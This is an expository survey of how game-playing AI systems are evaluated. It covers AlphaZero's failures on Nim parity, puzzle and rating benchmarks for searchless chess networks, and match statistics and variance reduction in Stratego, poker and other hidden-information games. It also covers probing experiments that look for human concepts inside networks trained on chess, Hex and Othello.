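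Neural networks have trouble learning parity, which is whether a count is odd or even, from examples. Changing a single digit reverses the answer, so a player who can't see one small part of the position has no idea who is winning. In chess or Go, a player who sees most of the board can usually make a good guess.

Zhou and Riis wrote their own version of AlphaZero and trained it on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. Its network was an LSTM, a type that reads its input in sequence. They rated each version against its predecessors and compared its outputs with the known solution. With five heaps, the network's value output correctly classified about 90% of positions as wins or losses after 500 rounds of training. With six heaps the figure was a little over 60%, and with seven it stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. The seven-heap policy was also barely better than choosing moves at random.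 The seven-heap program's rating still rose for a time before levelling off, because it measured only progress against earlier versions, which had not learned the solution either.

Even the five-heap program was a champion rather than an expert. In the starting position, its policy gave the winning move a probability of 97.9%. In another position, with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of nine, but the policy gave 97.4% to taking eight. After more than four million simulations, the winning move had received only about nine visits, or 0.00021% of the total. The search did better in a six-heap position. The policy's four most probable moves all lost, but the first of them had a probability of only 47.4%, and the search had found the winning move by 65,536 simulations.

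Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments to find the cause. In the first, they replaced the network with a table that stored a separate policy and value for each five-heap position. The table's policy reached about 80% accuracy, roughly twice the network's, but its value did no better than the network's. In the second, they kept the network but let each player take counters only from certain heaps. The best strategy then is to take one counter at a time, which doesn't involve parity, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training. Both results suggest that parity was the obstacle to learning the policy. But they come from one type of network with few variations, and Zhou and Riis do not claim to have proved that AlphaZero's method can't master Nim.

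They also built a chess position that works like a small game of Nim. Leela's policy gave 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning move. Its value estimate was higher for the winning move, and search found that move after evaluating three positions. Search may therefore hide the policy's weakness in ordinary chess.

In *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, Riis (2024) proved that a restricted kind of network, with a fixed number of layers and weights and thresholds confined to a fixed range, cannot play Nim perfectly on boards of every size if its only input is the current position. Ordinary networks don't satisfy all the conditions of the proof. Riis also trained two ordinary networks on a million 20-heap positions labelled with the winning moves. The network that received only the current position chose a winning move about 8% of the time. The one that also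 received the position before the opponent's last move did so 99.998% of the time.

The extra position helped because all its column counts were even. If the opponent then reduces a heap from nine (1001) to four (0100), the three digits that changed mark the columns that are now odd, so the network can compare the two versions of that heap and ignore the other 19. But the result rests on a single training run, and a perfect teacher supplied both the extra position and the answers. Riis did not test whether a network could learn the same thing by self-play.

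Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, did test it, in the impartial game of Chomp. Players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it together with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the top-left square loses. On square boards, the standard version of AlphaZero played every winning position in their sample games correctly. These boards have an easy solution, which is to leave two arms of equal length and then copy the opponent. On 9-by-10 and 10-by-11 boards, it got the first move wrong in all 60 games. With recent positions added to the input, the share of correct moves fell from 61% to 48% on the smaller board and from 47% to 46% on the larger. The added positions probably didn't help because they came from a program that hadn't learned the rule, whereas in Riis's experiment they came from perfect play.

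Adding an exact solver's best moves as a training target did help. On the 10 by 11 board, all 60 games were then free of mistakes, although the program still made mistakes in 6 of 35 positions reached by random moves. On the 9 by 10 board, 34 of 60 games were free of mistakes.

Kong and colleagues found the same gap in Connect Four, which is not an impartial game, so parity can't be the whole explanation. The standard program matched the solver on 79% of its moves in full games and in 59% of randomly reached positions, and it made at least one mistake in each of its 60 games. The additional target raised these shares to 85% and 77%, but the program still didn't play a perfect game. The solver scores faster wins higher, so some of the mismatches may have been slower wins. But in the game they analyse, the exact result changes between won, drawn and lost, which slower wins alone would not cause.

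### Puzzles and networks that play without search

Most chess positions have not been solved exactly, so testers use puzzles, which are positions with a single winning line that strong engines have checked. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues assembled 10,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess. Each has a difficulty rating, from 399 to 2867, based on how often people solve it. A program gets credit only if it plays the whole winning line correctly.

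Ruoss and colleagues trained their transformers to play without search, using 10 million human games from Lichess. They had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. The transformers, which had up to 270 million parameters, learned to predict the estimate from the position and the move. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest prediction.

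They also ran a tournament that included three versions each of AlphaZero and Leela, which chose moves by policy, by value, or by search with 400 simulations.

| Program | How it chooses | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Policy | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | Value after each move | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela | Policy | 2292 | 88.6% |
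| Leela | Value after each move | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 9 million parameters | Prediction for each move | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million parameters | Prediction for each move | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 milliseconds for each legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

Compared with the policy alone, search added 693 points to AlphaZero and 566 to Leela. Without search, Leela's newer network was only 52 points below AlphaZero with 400 simulations when it chose moves by value. Ruoss and colleagues warn against reading too much into such comparisons. The programs were trained differently, and AlphaZero and Leela receive the history of the game, while the networks in the new study do not.

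In the tournament, the largest network was rated 412 points below the version of Stockfish that had supplied its training data. In blitz games on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 against humans, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues used the 2299 figure to set the level of the tournament ratings, so the network's tournament rating matches it by design.

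Much of the 596-point difference may come from the two groups of opponents. If humans and bots on Lichess seldom play each other, they form separate rating pools, and the two ratings could reflect the same strength of play. The opponents' behaviour may matter too. Bots are more likely to punish a tactical slip, and they may play on in a hopeless position, where a human often resigns before the network has a chance to go wrong. One risk in playing on is a draw by repetition, because the network doesn't see the game's history and can't tell when a position is about to occur for the third time. Ruoss and colleagues had to add a workaround for this.

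Later in 2024, Monroe and Chalmers reported somewhat higher figures for their network of 243 million parameters. They played 1,000 games against the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues, with that network's rating fixed at 2299. Their network was rated 2347 when it chose moves by policy and 2385 when it chose by value, and it solved 93.5% and 97.6% of the puzzles, respectively. Choosing by policy takes one pass through the network per move, about a thirtieth of the computation that the network of Ruoss and colleagues uses. Choosing by value takes a pass for every legal move, and Monroe and Chalmers describe this as imitating a search one move deep. Both methods can be called "without search", although choosing by value takes much more computation.

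Puzzle scores do not always track ratings. The smallest network of Ruoss and colleagues solved about as many puzzles as Leela's policy but was rated 267 points lower, which corresponds to an expected score of about 18% against Leela's policy. A puzzle has one winning line, but positions in ordinary games often have several reasonable moves, and the small differences between them add up. Exact matching also counts a different move as a failure even if it still wins. A failed puzzle also does not show whether an inner layer of the network favoured the right move before later layers dropped it.

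Some positions from real games show weaknesses that depend on the type of search. Zhou and Riis describe a game against Stockfish in which Leela missed a forced checkmate in five moves. Leela's policy gave the first move of the mate a probability of 16.5%, the second highest of any move, but its search had not found the mate after more than a million positions. They note that alpha-beta search would typically find it almost immediately.

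Monroe and Chalmers give a contrasting example in which Leela had set up a fortress, a defence that the stronger side can't break through. Their network assigned a probability of 92.8% to the only move that held the fortress and put the chance of a draw at 76.3%. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still gave an evaluation that normally means a near-certain win, but the game ended in a draw.

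### Checks that need no known answer

When no solver or trusted engine can settle a position, a tester can still check whether a program's evaluations agree with each other. Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the value of a Go position, or of a chess position without pawns or castling rights. If there are pawns, only a left-to-right reflection preserves the value. Reordering the heaps in Nim doesn't change a position's value either. If a program gives two equivalent positions clearly different values, at least one of those values must be wrong.

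The design of some networks doesn't guarantee that they treat equivalent positions the same way. The network that Zhou and Riis used reads the heaps in sequence, so reordering them could change its output. Haque and colleagues counted each set of symmetrical endgame positions only once, so their error rates can't show whether Leela plays a position correctly but its mirror image wrongly. They suggested testing this in future work.

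A second kind of check compares a position's value with the values of the positions that follow it. The position's value should equal the value after the best move, with the sign reversed. If there is only one legal move, the tester doesn't need to work out which move is best.

The policy and the value can also contradict each other. In the five-heap Nim position above, the policy gave 97.4% to a move after which the program's estimated chance of winning was 0.14%, and 0.4% to another move after which the estimate was 12.5%. A tester who didn't know the parity rule could tell from these numbers that something was wrong, but couldn't use them to find the right move, since both of these moves lose. Smaller disagreements are normal because the policy predicts visits rather than values.

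Passing symmetry tests is weak evidence of skill. Zhou and Riis's value network estimated almost exactly even chances of winning after every move from the starting position with seven heaps. A network that did this in every position would pass every symmetry test while failing to distinguish winning positions from losing ones.

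## Measuring strength in games with hidden information

In chess, Go, Hex and Nim, both players see the whole position, so a solver can find the best move in any position it can calculate. In Stratego, poker and some variants of chess, each player sees only part of the position. Results are harder to interpret in these games, and testers have fewer other methods available.

### Why hidden information complicates testing

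Good play in such games has to be partly random, because an opponent who can predict a player's choices can exploit them. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) uses a variant of matching pennies as an example. Two players secretly choose heads or tails. The first player gets 1 point if both choose heads, 2 points if both choose tails and nothing if they differ, and the second player loses whatever the first gains. The best strategy for both is to choose heads with probability 2/3. The first player's average score is then as follows.

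| First player's strategy | Opponent always heads | Opponent always tails | Opponent heads 2/3 of the time | Opponent heads 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 2/3 of the time | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Always heads | 1.00 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

A perfect opponent in this game chooses heads two thirds of the time. Against that opponent, "always heads" scores as well as the best strategy, even though it gets nothing against "always tails". A perfect program gave Hex ratings a fixed zero point, but here scores against a perfect opponent don't distinguish a sound strategy from "always heads".

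The value of a move also depends on what the player would have done if their hidden pieces had been different, as Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. Their main example is Stratego, in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and wins by capturing the opponent's Flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it attacks or is attacked, when both pieces are revealed and the weaker one leaves the board.

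*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder et al., 2022) describes a bluff by DeepNash, DeepMind's Stratego network. DeepNash chased an opponent's 8 with an unrevealed Scout (rank 2). The opponent thought the Scout was the 10, the highest piece, and lost a Spy trying to capture it. The bluff works only if the same player would sometimes chase an 8 with a real 10. A tester therefore can't judge the move from the position alone, as they could in a chess endgame. They also need to know how often DeepNash would make the move with each piece it might have had there.

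Checking all these cases is out of the question in Stratego. Sokota and colleagues put the number of possible piece configurations at over 10^33, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker. (Perolat and colleagues give 10^66, roughly the square of that number, which fits a count of both players' setups together.)

Luck adds noise to game results. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) point out in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* that even a perfect player should occasionally lose to one who moves at random. According to Sokota and colleagues, randomised play can also make a player's lead over a much weaker opponent smaller than both players' results against a third player would predict, so rating differences may not add up.

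Stratego also lacks a strong reference program. DeepNash won between 97.9% and 100% of 800 games against each of five older programs. Ataraxos, a newer program by Sokota and colleagues, won 97 to 99 games out of 100 against the same five, a slightly lower share in every case. But Ataraxos did better against top human players, so the five older programs are too weak to show which of the two is stronger. Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a direct match, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works.

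### Ataraxos against Pim Niemeijer

Ataraxos learned by self-play and uses a separate network to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, it samples possible arrangements of those pieces and plays out candidate moves from each, using its own policy for both sides. It then shifts the policy slightly towards the moves with the best average value and samples its move from the adjusted policy. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training cost less than $8,000.

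In the main test, Ataraxos played Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. They played 20 games over three weeks, which gave him time to rest and prepare. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, so he could safely keep exploiting any weakness he found. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4, a score of 85%.

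Sokota and colleagues tested whether luck could explain the result, using the 16 decisive games. If the sides are equal, all 2^16 = 65,536 sequences of wins and losses are equally likely. Ataraxos wins every game in one sequence and loses exactly one game in 16 others, since the loss can come in any game. The probability of 15 or more wins is therefore 17/65,536, or about 0.00026.

This calculation treats the games as separate coin tosses, but Sokota and colleagues warn that they were far from independent. Niemeijer could change his play in response to earlier games, so a discovery in the fifth game could affect all the later ones. If the results are positively correlated, 20 games give less information than 20 independent ones. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the match gave only as much information as five independent games. Even winning all five would then have a probability of 1/32,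 or about 0.03. But Niemeijer's freedom to adapt should have helped him, unless he lost games by experimenting, so it doesn't easily explain such a lopsided score.

Ataraxos also played visitors at the 2025 Stratego World Championship, where it won 38 demonstration games and lost 2.

In Barrage, a shorter form of Stratego with eight pieces per side, a version of Ataraxos played four series of 50 games against three leading players. The first three series used the policy without search.

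| Opponent | Version | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg, ranked fourth | Policy | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Sébastien Crot, ranked third | Policy | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Pim Niemeijer, ranked first | Policy | 26 | 21 | 3 |
| Pim Niemeijer, ranked first | With search | 31 | 14 | 5 |

The combined record would be very unlikely if the two sides were equal, but the third series alone is weak evidence, since an equal player would win at least 26 of 47 decisive games about 28% of the time. Sokota and colleagues conclude that search helped substantially, especially since Niemeijer had already played 50 games against the same setups. But the improvement from 55% to 67% has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so these two series can't establish it. Their tests in full Stratego, where search added about 120 Elo points, are better evidence that it helps.

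### The earlier claims for DeepNash

DeepNash played 50 ranked Stratego games on the website Gravon over two weeks in April 2022 and won 42 of them. This put it third in both the site's 2022 and all-time rankings. DeepMind (2022) described the all-time result as a top-three place among human experts on the largest online Stratego platform.

Sokota and colleagues object that most players had left Gravon by then, and that the site's final ranking for 2022 lists only 25. DeepNash's opponents were well below the top human level. They also did not know that they were facing a program, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses peculiar to one, or to expect a trick that worked once to work again. Sokota and colleagues were presenting a rival program, but later results support their objection. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9. Its losses included games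 against Niemeijer and most of the other highest-ranked players it met. That record is consistent with the "human expert level" that Perolat and colleagues claimed, but not with a place among the world's best three.

Perolat and colleagues also describe DeepNash as robust against opponents who try to exploit it. They base this on a proof that an idealised form of the training method converges to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. The proof doesn't cover the trained network, which only approximates that method. The Gravon games were also a poor test of the claim because the opponents didn't know there was a fixed strategy to exploit.

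### Fog of War chess and Generals.io

In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares they can move to, and win by capturing the king. Zhang and Sandholm's program Obscuro keeps a list of all the positions consistent with its observations, often up to a million. It samples a few hundred of them and searches from those, using Stockfish's neural network to evaluate positions.

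Unlike the Stratego researchers, Zhang and Sandholm had a useful reference program, the previous best for this game, and Obscuro scored 85% against it over 1,000 games. Obscuro also played 117 games against people rated from 1450 to 2006. The researchers excluded 17 games for reasons such as lost connections and opponents who left early or lost on purpose, and Obscuro won 97 of the remaining 100. Even if all 17 counted as losses, it would have won 83%. It also beat the top-ranked player, rated 2318, by 16 games to 4. Obscuro and this player played ten games on each of two days, so the human had one night to study the first ten.

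Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, entered their program in ordinary online competition. Generals.io is a fast strategy game in which each player sees only the area around their own territory and tries to capture the opponent's base. Over two months, the program won 946 of 1,147 rated games and was first in all ten weekly standings. Straka and colleagues note that these standings are one continuous record rather than ten independent tests. They also recalculated everyone's ratings from 173,776 games. The program came first under all six settings they tried, but with Elo ratings, the chance that some other player was at least as strong ranged from 0.3% to 25%, depending on how far each game moves a rating.

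They report separate records against the two highest-rated humans, who play as Mithraaaa and shimatetsu. The table below compares these records with those from the two championship-level matches. The lower bound is the smallest long-run win rate in decisive games that would give the program a 5% chance of a record at least this good.

| Program and opponent | Wins | Losses | Draws | Probability of at least this many wins between equals | Lower bound |
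|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ataraxos – Niemeijer | 15 | 1 | 4 | 0.00026 | 74% |
| Obscuro – top-ranked player | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0.0059 | 60% |
| Generals.io program – Mithraaaa | 189 | 67 | 0 | under 10^−14 | 68% |
| Generals.io program – shimatetsu | 32 | 18 | 0 | 0.032 | 51% |

A smaller probability can result from more games rather than a larger advantage. The result against Mithraaaa has by far the smallest probability because there were so many games, but its lower bound is below that of Ataraxos. All the probabilities in the table are one-sided, so they count only results in the program's favour. Zhang and Sandholm report 0.0118 for their match, twice the figure here, because they also count equally lopsided defeats. The same two-sided test gives about 0.065 for the result against shimatetsu, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Every figure in the table also depends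 on the assumption that the games are independent.

### Taking luck out of poker results

Measuring strength in poker takes far more games than these because the results depend so much on the cards dealt. In 2015, the program Claudico lost to four professionals by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand). Professionals consider that a huge margin, but after 80,000 hands it was only on the edge of statistical significance.

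*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) introduced a way to get more information from each hand by subtracting an estimate of how much luck contributed to the result. The method can estimate luck from the cards, because their probabilities are public, and from the program's own random choices, because the tester knows its strategy.

In an invented game, a program is equally likely to get a good or a bad card. It bets with 75% of its good cards and 25% of its bad ones, and otherwise checks (declines to bet). With a good card, it wins 6 chips if it bets and 2 if it checks. With a bad card, it loses 6 if it bets and 2 if it checks. It wins an average of 1 chip per hand, but the tester doesn't know this and has only rough estimates of the four results, which are +5, +1, −5 and −1 in the order above.

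1. From the estimates and the known strategy, the tester works out that a good card is worth 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 4 chips and a bad card −2. Before the deal, the hand is therefore worth 1.
2. To correct for the card, the tester adds the estimated value before the deal minus the value after it. This takes away 3 chips for a good card and adds 3 for a bad one.
3. To correct for the program's random choice, the tester adds the value before the choice minus the estimate after it.

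| Card and choice | Probability | Result | Card correction | Choice correction | Adjusted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, bet | 37.5% | +6 | −3 | 4 − 5 = −1 | +2 |
| Good, check | 12.5% | +2 | −3 | 4 − 1 = +3 | +2 |
| Bad, bet | 12.5% | −6 | +3 | −2 + 5 = +3 | 0 |
| Bad, check | 37.5% | −2 | +3 | −2 + 1 = −1 | 0 |

The adjusted results still average 1 chip, although every estimate was wrong by a chip. Each correction averages zero over the possible outcomes, so bad estimates leave more noise in the result but can't bias it. Here the standard deviation falls from 4.4 chips to 1, so the tester needs about a nineteenth as many hands for the same precision.

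AIVAT also uses the fact that the opponent can't see the program's card and would have responded to a bet the same way whatever the card. Three quarters of the program's bets come with a good card, so the tester can count every bet as 0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 6 = 3 chips and, similarly, every check as −1. This removes the luck of the program's own card without a separate correction. After a similar averaged correction for the program's choice between betting and checking, a bet counts as 1.5 chips and a check as 0.5, and the standard deviation falls to 0.5.

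In a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, Burch and colleagues' method reduced the standard deviation from 26.0 chips to 8.1. Correcting for the cards alone reduced it only to 21.3. To measure a win rate to within 5 big blinds per 100 hands, a tester would need about 260,000 hands without their method and 25,000 with it. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that the method worked even better for the poker program DeepStack, which had better value estimates.

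The tester must choose the estimates before seeing the results. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) examined 10,000 hands that the poker program Pluribus played against professionals. Pluribus lost chips overall, but a proper AIVAT analysis showed it to be the stronger side, a result Kim and Sandholm accept. By fitting the estimates to the same hands afterwards, however, they could make any player look like a highly significant winner or loser. One set of estimates had all 14 players winning about two big blinds per hand, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss.

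The Stratego, Fog of War chess and Generals.io results above are plain counts of wins and losses. Stratego has no dealt cards, but a tester who knows a program's move probabilities could in principle correct for the program's random choices in the same way.

### One champion or many opponents

A match against a champion tests a program against the strongest play available, by someone with the skill to find its weaknesses. Niemeijer also had the time and a financial reason to look for them. But a match like this tests the program against only one person's ideas. A weaker player with an unusual style might do better, and a flaw that comes up by chance in one game in 50 has a two-in-three chance of never appearing in a 20-game match.

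Varied opponents test a program against more playing styles, though each opponent usually plays too few games to learn much about the program. Their results also help show how much luck a game involves. In Generals.io, players rated below 80 won 40 of 346 games against a program that beat the best humans, so a few losses to weak players don't prove that a program has a serious flaw.

Neither kind of test puts an upper limit on exploitability, which is how much a program would lose to the opponent best suited to beat it. Human players may share habits that hide a program's weakness. In the matching-pennies example, "always heads" scores 0.80 against people who choose heads 80% of the time, more than the 0.67 that perfect play would score, but it scores nothing against "always tails". Kubicek and colleagues could calculate exploitability exactly only in small games, and Perolat and colleagues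 consider finding the best opponent computationally intractable in Stratego. Sokota and colleagues found that reducing the randomness of Ataraxos's play too quickly in training brought rapid early gains but often left it easy to exploit.

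## Testing whether a network represents human concepts

Researchers use ratings, matches and test positions to evaluate a program by its moves and outputs. They can also examine the activations of the network's inner layers. They usually do this by probing, which means trying to predict a human concept, such as a threat of checkmate, from the activations alone.

### How a probe works

A probe is a small model that predicts one property of the position from the activations of one layer. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) used probes to test whether AlphaZero represents human chess concepts.

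1. They defined each concept as a function that gives a number for any position. Having both bishops, for example, equals 1 if the player to move has a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise.
2. They took positions from 100,000 human games, removed duplicates and had a program compute each concept's value. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positions with and without the concept.
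3. They ran AlphaZero's network on these positions and recorded the 16,384 activations at the end of a layer.
4. They fitted the probe to as many as 100,000 positions, leaving the network itself unchanged.
5. They tested the probe on positions that had played no part in the fitting.
6. They repeated all this for every layer, for versions of the network saved during training, and for several controls.

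A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

g(z) = w·z + b

Here z is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe converts the sum into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), and answers yes above 50%. Fitting means choosing w and b to minimise

average of (prediction − label)² + λ Σ|w|

The second term penalises large weights and sets most of them to zero, so the probe uses only a small share of the activations. McGrath and colleagues kept the probe this simple because a more powerful one could compute the concept even if the network had not.

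Having both bishops shows why controls matter. One grid of 64 numbers in the input marks the player's bishops with 1s. Suppose a probe gives each of these numbers a weight of 10 and sets b to −15. With two bishops, the sum is 20 − 15 = 5, which converts to a probability of 99.3%. With one bishop, it is −5, or 0.7%. This probe doesn't need the network, and it is wrong only in the rare positions where a pawn promotion has given a player two bishops on the same colour. A probe that is equally accurate at layer 10 therefore shows only that the network has kept the information from the input.

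A threat of mate in one depends on how several pieces work together, which a weighted sum of their locations can't capture. If a linear probe predicts the threat poorly from the input but well from layer 10, the layers in between have made the threat easier to read from the network's activations. They haven't added information, since the input already contains the whole position.

A second useful control is to probe an untrained network, because even random weights turn the board into thousands of new combinations of squares, and some of these may happen to correlate with the concept. A third control replaces the labels with random numbers to check that the probe can't fit arbitrary labels. In the journal version of the study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), probes for random labels scored zero at every layer and training step.

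### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues took 93 concepts, such as mobility, king safety and threats, from the hand-written evaluation function in Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess engine. They wrote programs for another 116, including forks, pins and many features of pawn structure. Software labelled all the positions, so the label for a concept like king safety is Stockfish's estimate rather than a human judgment.

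A yes-or-no probe scored 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, so 90% accuracy scored 0.8. For concepts with a range of values, the score was r², the share of the variation that the probe predicts. The network had 20 layers and trained for a million steps.

| Concept | Result |
|---|---|
| Number of pieces on each side | Easy to predict everywhere, including from the input |
| Stockfish's total evaluation | Very low early in training; above 0.75 after layer 10 from 64,000 steps on |
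| Being in check; being able to capture the queen | Rises over the first layers of the trained network |
| Opponent's threat of mate in one | Keeps rising through the network |
| Stockfish's scores for threats and for material imbalance | Peak at an early layer, then drop sharply |
| Number of pawns on squares of a particular colour relative to a bishop | Low even at its best |

Many concepts were hard to predict until about 32,000 training steps, then quickly became easier to predict. AlphaZero's opening moves changed rapidly in the same period. A second training run with different random starting weights gave similar results, so the pattern isn't unique to one run.

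The gradual rise over the early layers fits the network's convolutional design, in which a capture by a distant bishop becomes readable only after several layers. The later drop for threats and imbalance may occur because the network uses the information and then discards it, or because it re-encodes the information in a form that a linear probe can't read.

Most of the concepts that probes recovered poorly concern pawns, and a few scored close to zero at every layer and step. Pawns are more numerous than other pieces, so a probe may need more weights to track them, and the penalty discourages that. The low scores therefore don't mean that AlphaZero plays pawns badly. McGrath and colleagues describe a similar problem with the penalty for captures of the queen. Suppose the network marked a capturable queen with a positive activation at the queen's square. A complete probe would need a weight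 for each of the 64 squares, but the penalty might leave weights only on the squares where queens are captured most often. The probe would then miss captures on the other squares, even though the network had encoded them.

Even a probe's mistakes can be informative. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total evaluation was furthest off. In all 12 of those where the probe rated White's position too highly, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such captures because its search plays out exchanges before evaluating. AlphaZero's network evaluates positions without this step, so accounting for the capture is more useful there.

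To relate the concepts to AlphaZero's evaluation of positions, McGrath and colleagues also predicted its value output from a weighted sum of concepts. Material began to matter at around 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000, which fits former world champion Vladimir Kramnik's comments on games between versions from these stages. The weights of the pieces approached textbook values by about 128,000 steps. But these results are correlations, and the researchers say their probes don't show what causes AlphaZero's moves.

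### Comparing probes with play in Hex

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) added a second test for each concept, which checks whether the network plays as the concept requires. The paper used an eight-layer network, the best of Jones's Hex networks for the 9 by 9 board.

The study uses nine patterns that Hex players teach to beginners. The simplest is the bridge, in which two stones of one colour have two empty cells between them, each touching both stones. If the opponent takes one cell, the player can connect the stones by taking the other. Six more patterns involve making or blocking connections in the middle of the board, at the edges, or in ladders (runs of forced moves along an edge). The last two are negative concepts, which identify cells where a player should not move. A dead cell can't affect the result, whoever fills it, and a captured cell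 effectively belongs to one player already.

For each concept, Lovering and colleagues generated about 2,500 boards. To make boards without the concept, they scattered the pattern's stones at random, keeping the total number of stones the same. As a control, they moved every cell to a new location, using the same rearrangement for all boards, and trained probes on the shuffled boards. A shuffled board contains the same information but isn't a meaningful Hex position. They then calculated selectivity, which is the real probe's accuracy minus the control's. For example, accuracies of 95% on real boards and 70% on shuffled ones would give a selectivity of 25 points.

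The behavioural tests used 100 boards per concept. For the seven positive concepts, the researchers linked the pattern to the edges of the board, gave the opponent a nearly complete chain, and had the opponent attack the pattern. The program won if it replied correctly every time and lost otherwise. The researchers needed these forced positions because AlphaZero gets no reward for winning quickly. In one already won position, the program took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 games, so a slow move doesn't prove that it missed the fast one. For the two negative concepts, the program passed if it never filled the useless cell during the rest of the game.

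By the end of training, the program used all seven positive concepts to win, and probes could detect them. Probes worked slightly less well on patterns not yet linked to the edges, which could matter only later in the game. They detected these long-term patterns best in the middle layers, and patterns that could decide the game at once best in the last layers. Lovering and colleagues suggest two explanations, neither of which they tested. Immediate wins may need information from the whole board, which takes more layers to gather, or they may be represented close to the output because they feed directly into the choice of move.

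Results on the behavioural tests began to improve about halfway through training, before the probe results did. The program also passed the tests earlier with search than with the policy alone. Lovering and colleagues conclude that search discovers a concept first and that the network learns it later by imitating the search. This is plausible, but search could pass some tests by calculating a win a few moves away, so an early pass shows that the program can handle the position but not that it recognises the pattern.

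Probes detected the ladder patterns easily from early on, but the control did well too, so selectivity was low. Ladders run along the edge and can appear in relatively few places, which probably made them easy to spot without any knowledge of Hex. The negative concepts were harder to read from the activations than the others. The program also still filled useless cells in 25% of the tests, which is consistent with the weak probe results. However, wasting a move in a won game doesn't change the result, so training gave AlphaZero little incentive to learn the concept.

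Lovering and colleagues note two limits of their study. All the positive tests involve interrupting an opponent who is about to win, so a general habit of blocking wins could explain part of the network's success. They also did not alter the network's encoding of a concept to see whether its moves changed.

### Networks that learn from lists of moves

Researchers have made such alterations in networks that play Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board, and each move must trap a line of opposing discs, which then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li et al., 2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer that learns only to predict the next move from the earlier ones, without being given the rules or a picture of the board.

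Li and colleagues needed a nonlinear probe to recover the contents of the squares from the activations of a network trained to predict Othello moves. When they edited the activations to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to match. Suppose a row has a black disc on c4, a white disc on d4 and nothing on e4. Black can play e4 because this traps the white disc. If an edit turns the encoded disc on d4 black, e4 no longer traps anything in that row. A network that uses the encoded board should then give e4 a lower probability, unless the move traps discs in another direction.

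*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda et al., 2023) showed that the network encodes each disc as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, and that a linear probe is enough to read this encoding. Let m = +1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t = +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. A disc is black when m × t = +1. No weighted sum of m and t gives the right colour in all four cases, which is the smallest case of the parity problem from Nim. A linear probe for "black" therefore fails, even though a linear probe for "mine" works on the same activations.

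This simple encoding makes editing easier. Nanda and colleagues changed the represented owner of a disc by adding a direction to the activations, and the predicted moves changed accordingly. They also found linear encodings of which discs a move flips.

Adam Karvonen's Chess-GPT, presented in 2024, extended the experiment to chess. It learned to predict the next character in written records of human games. Linear probes recovered the board from its activations, and editing the encoded board changed its moves. Copying the text isn't enough to track the board, because a move such as "Nf3" gives the knight's destination but usually not its starting square. A network that reliably predicts legal moves therefore has to keep track of the pieces somehow.

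### Whether this amounts to a model of the game

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says the original question was whether such networks learn a representation of the world or only surface statistics, meaning which moves tend to follow which. The editing experiments are the best evidence against surface statistics alone. Editing the encoded board leaves the list of moves unchanged, so a network that relied only on that list would not be expected to switch to moves that fit the new board.

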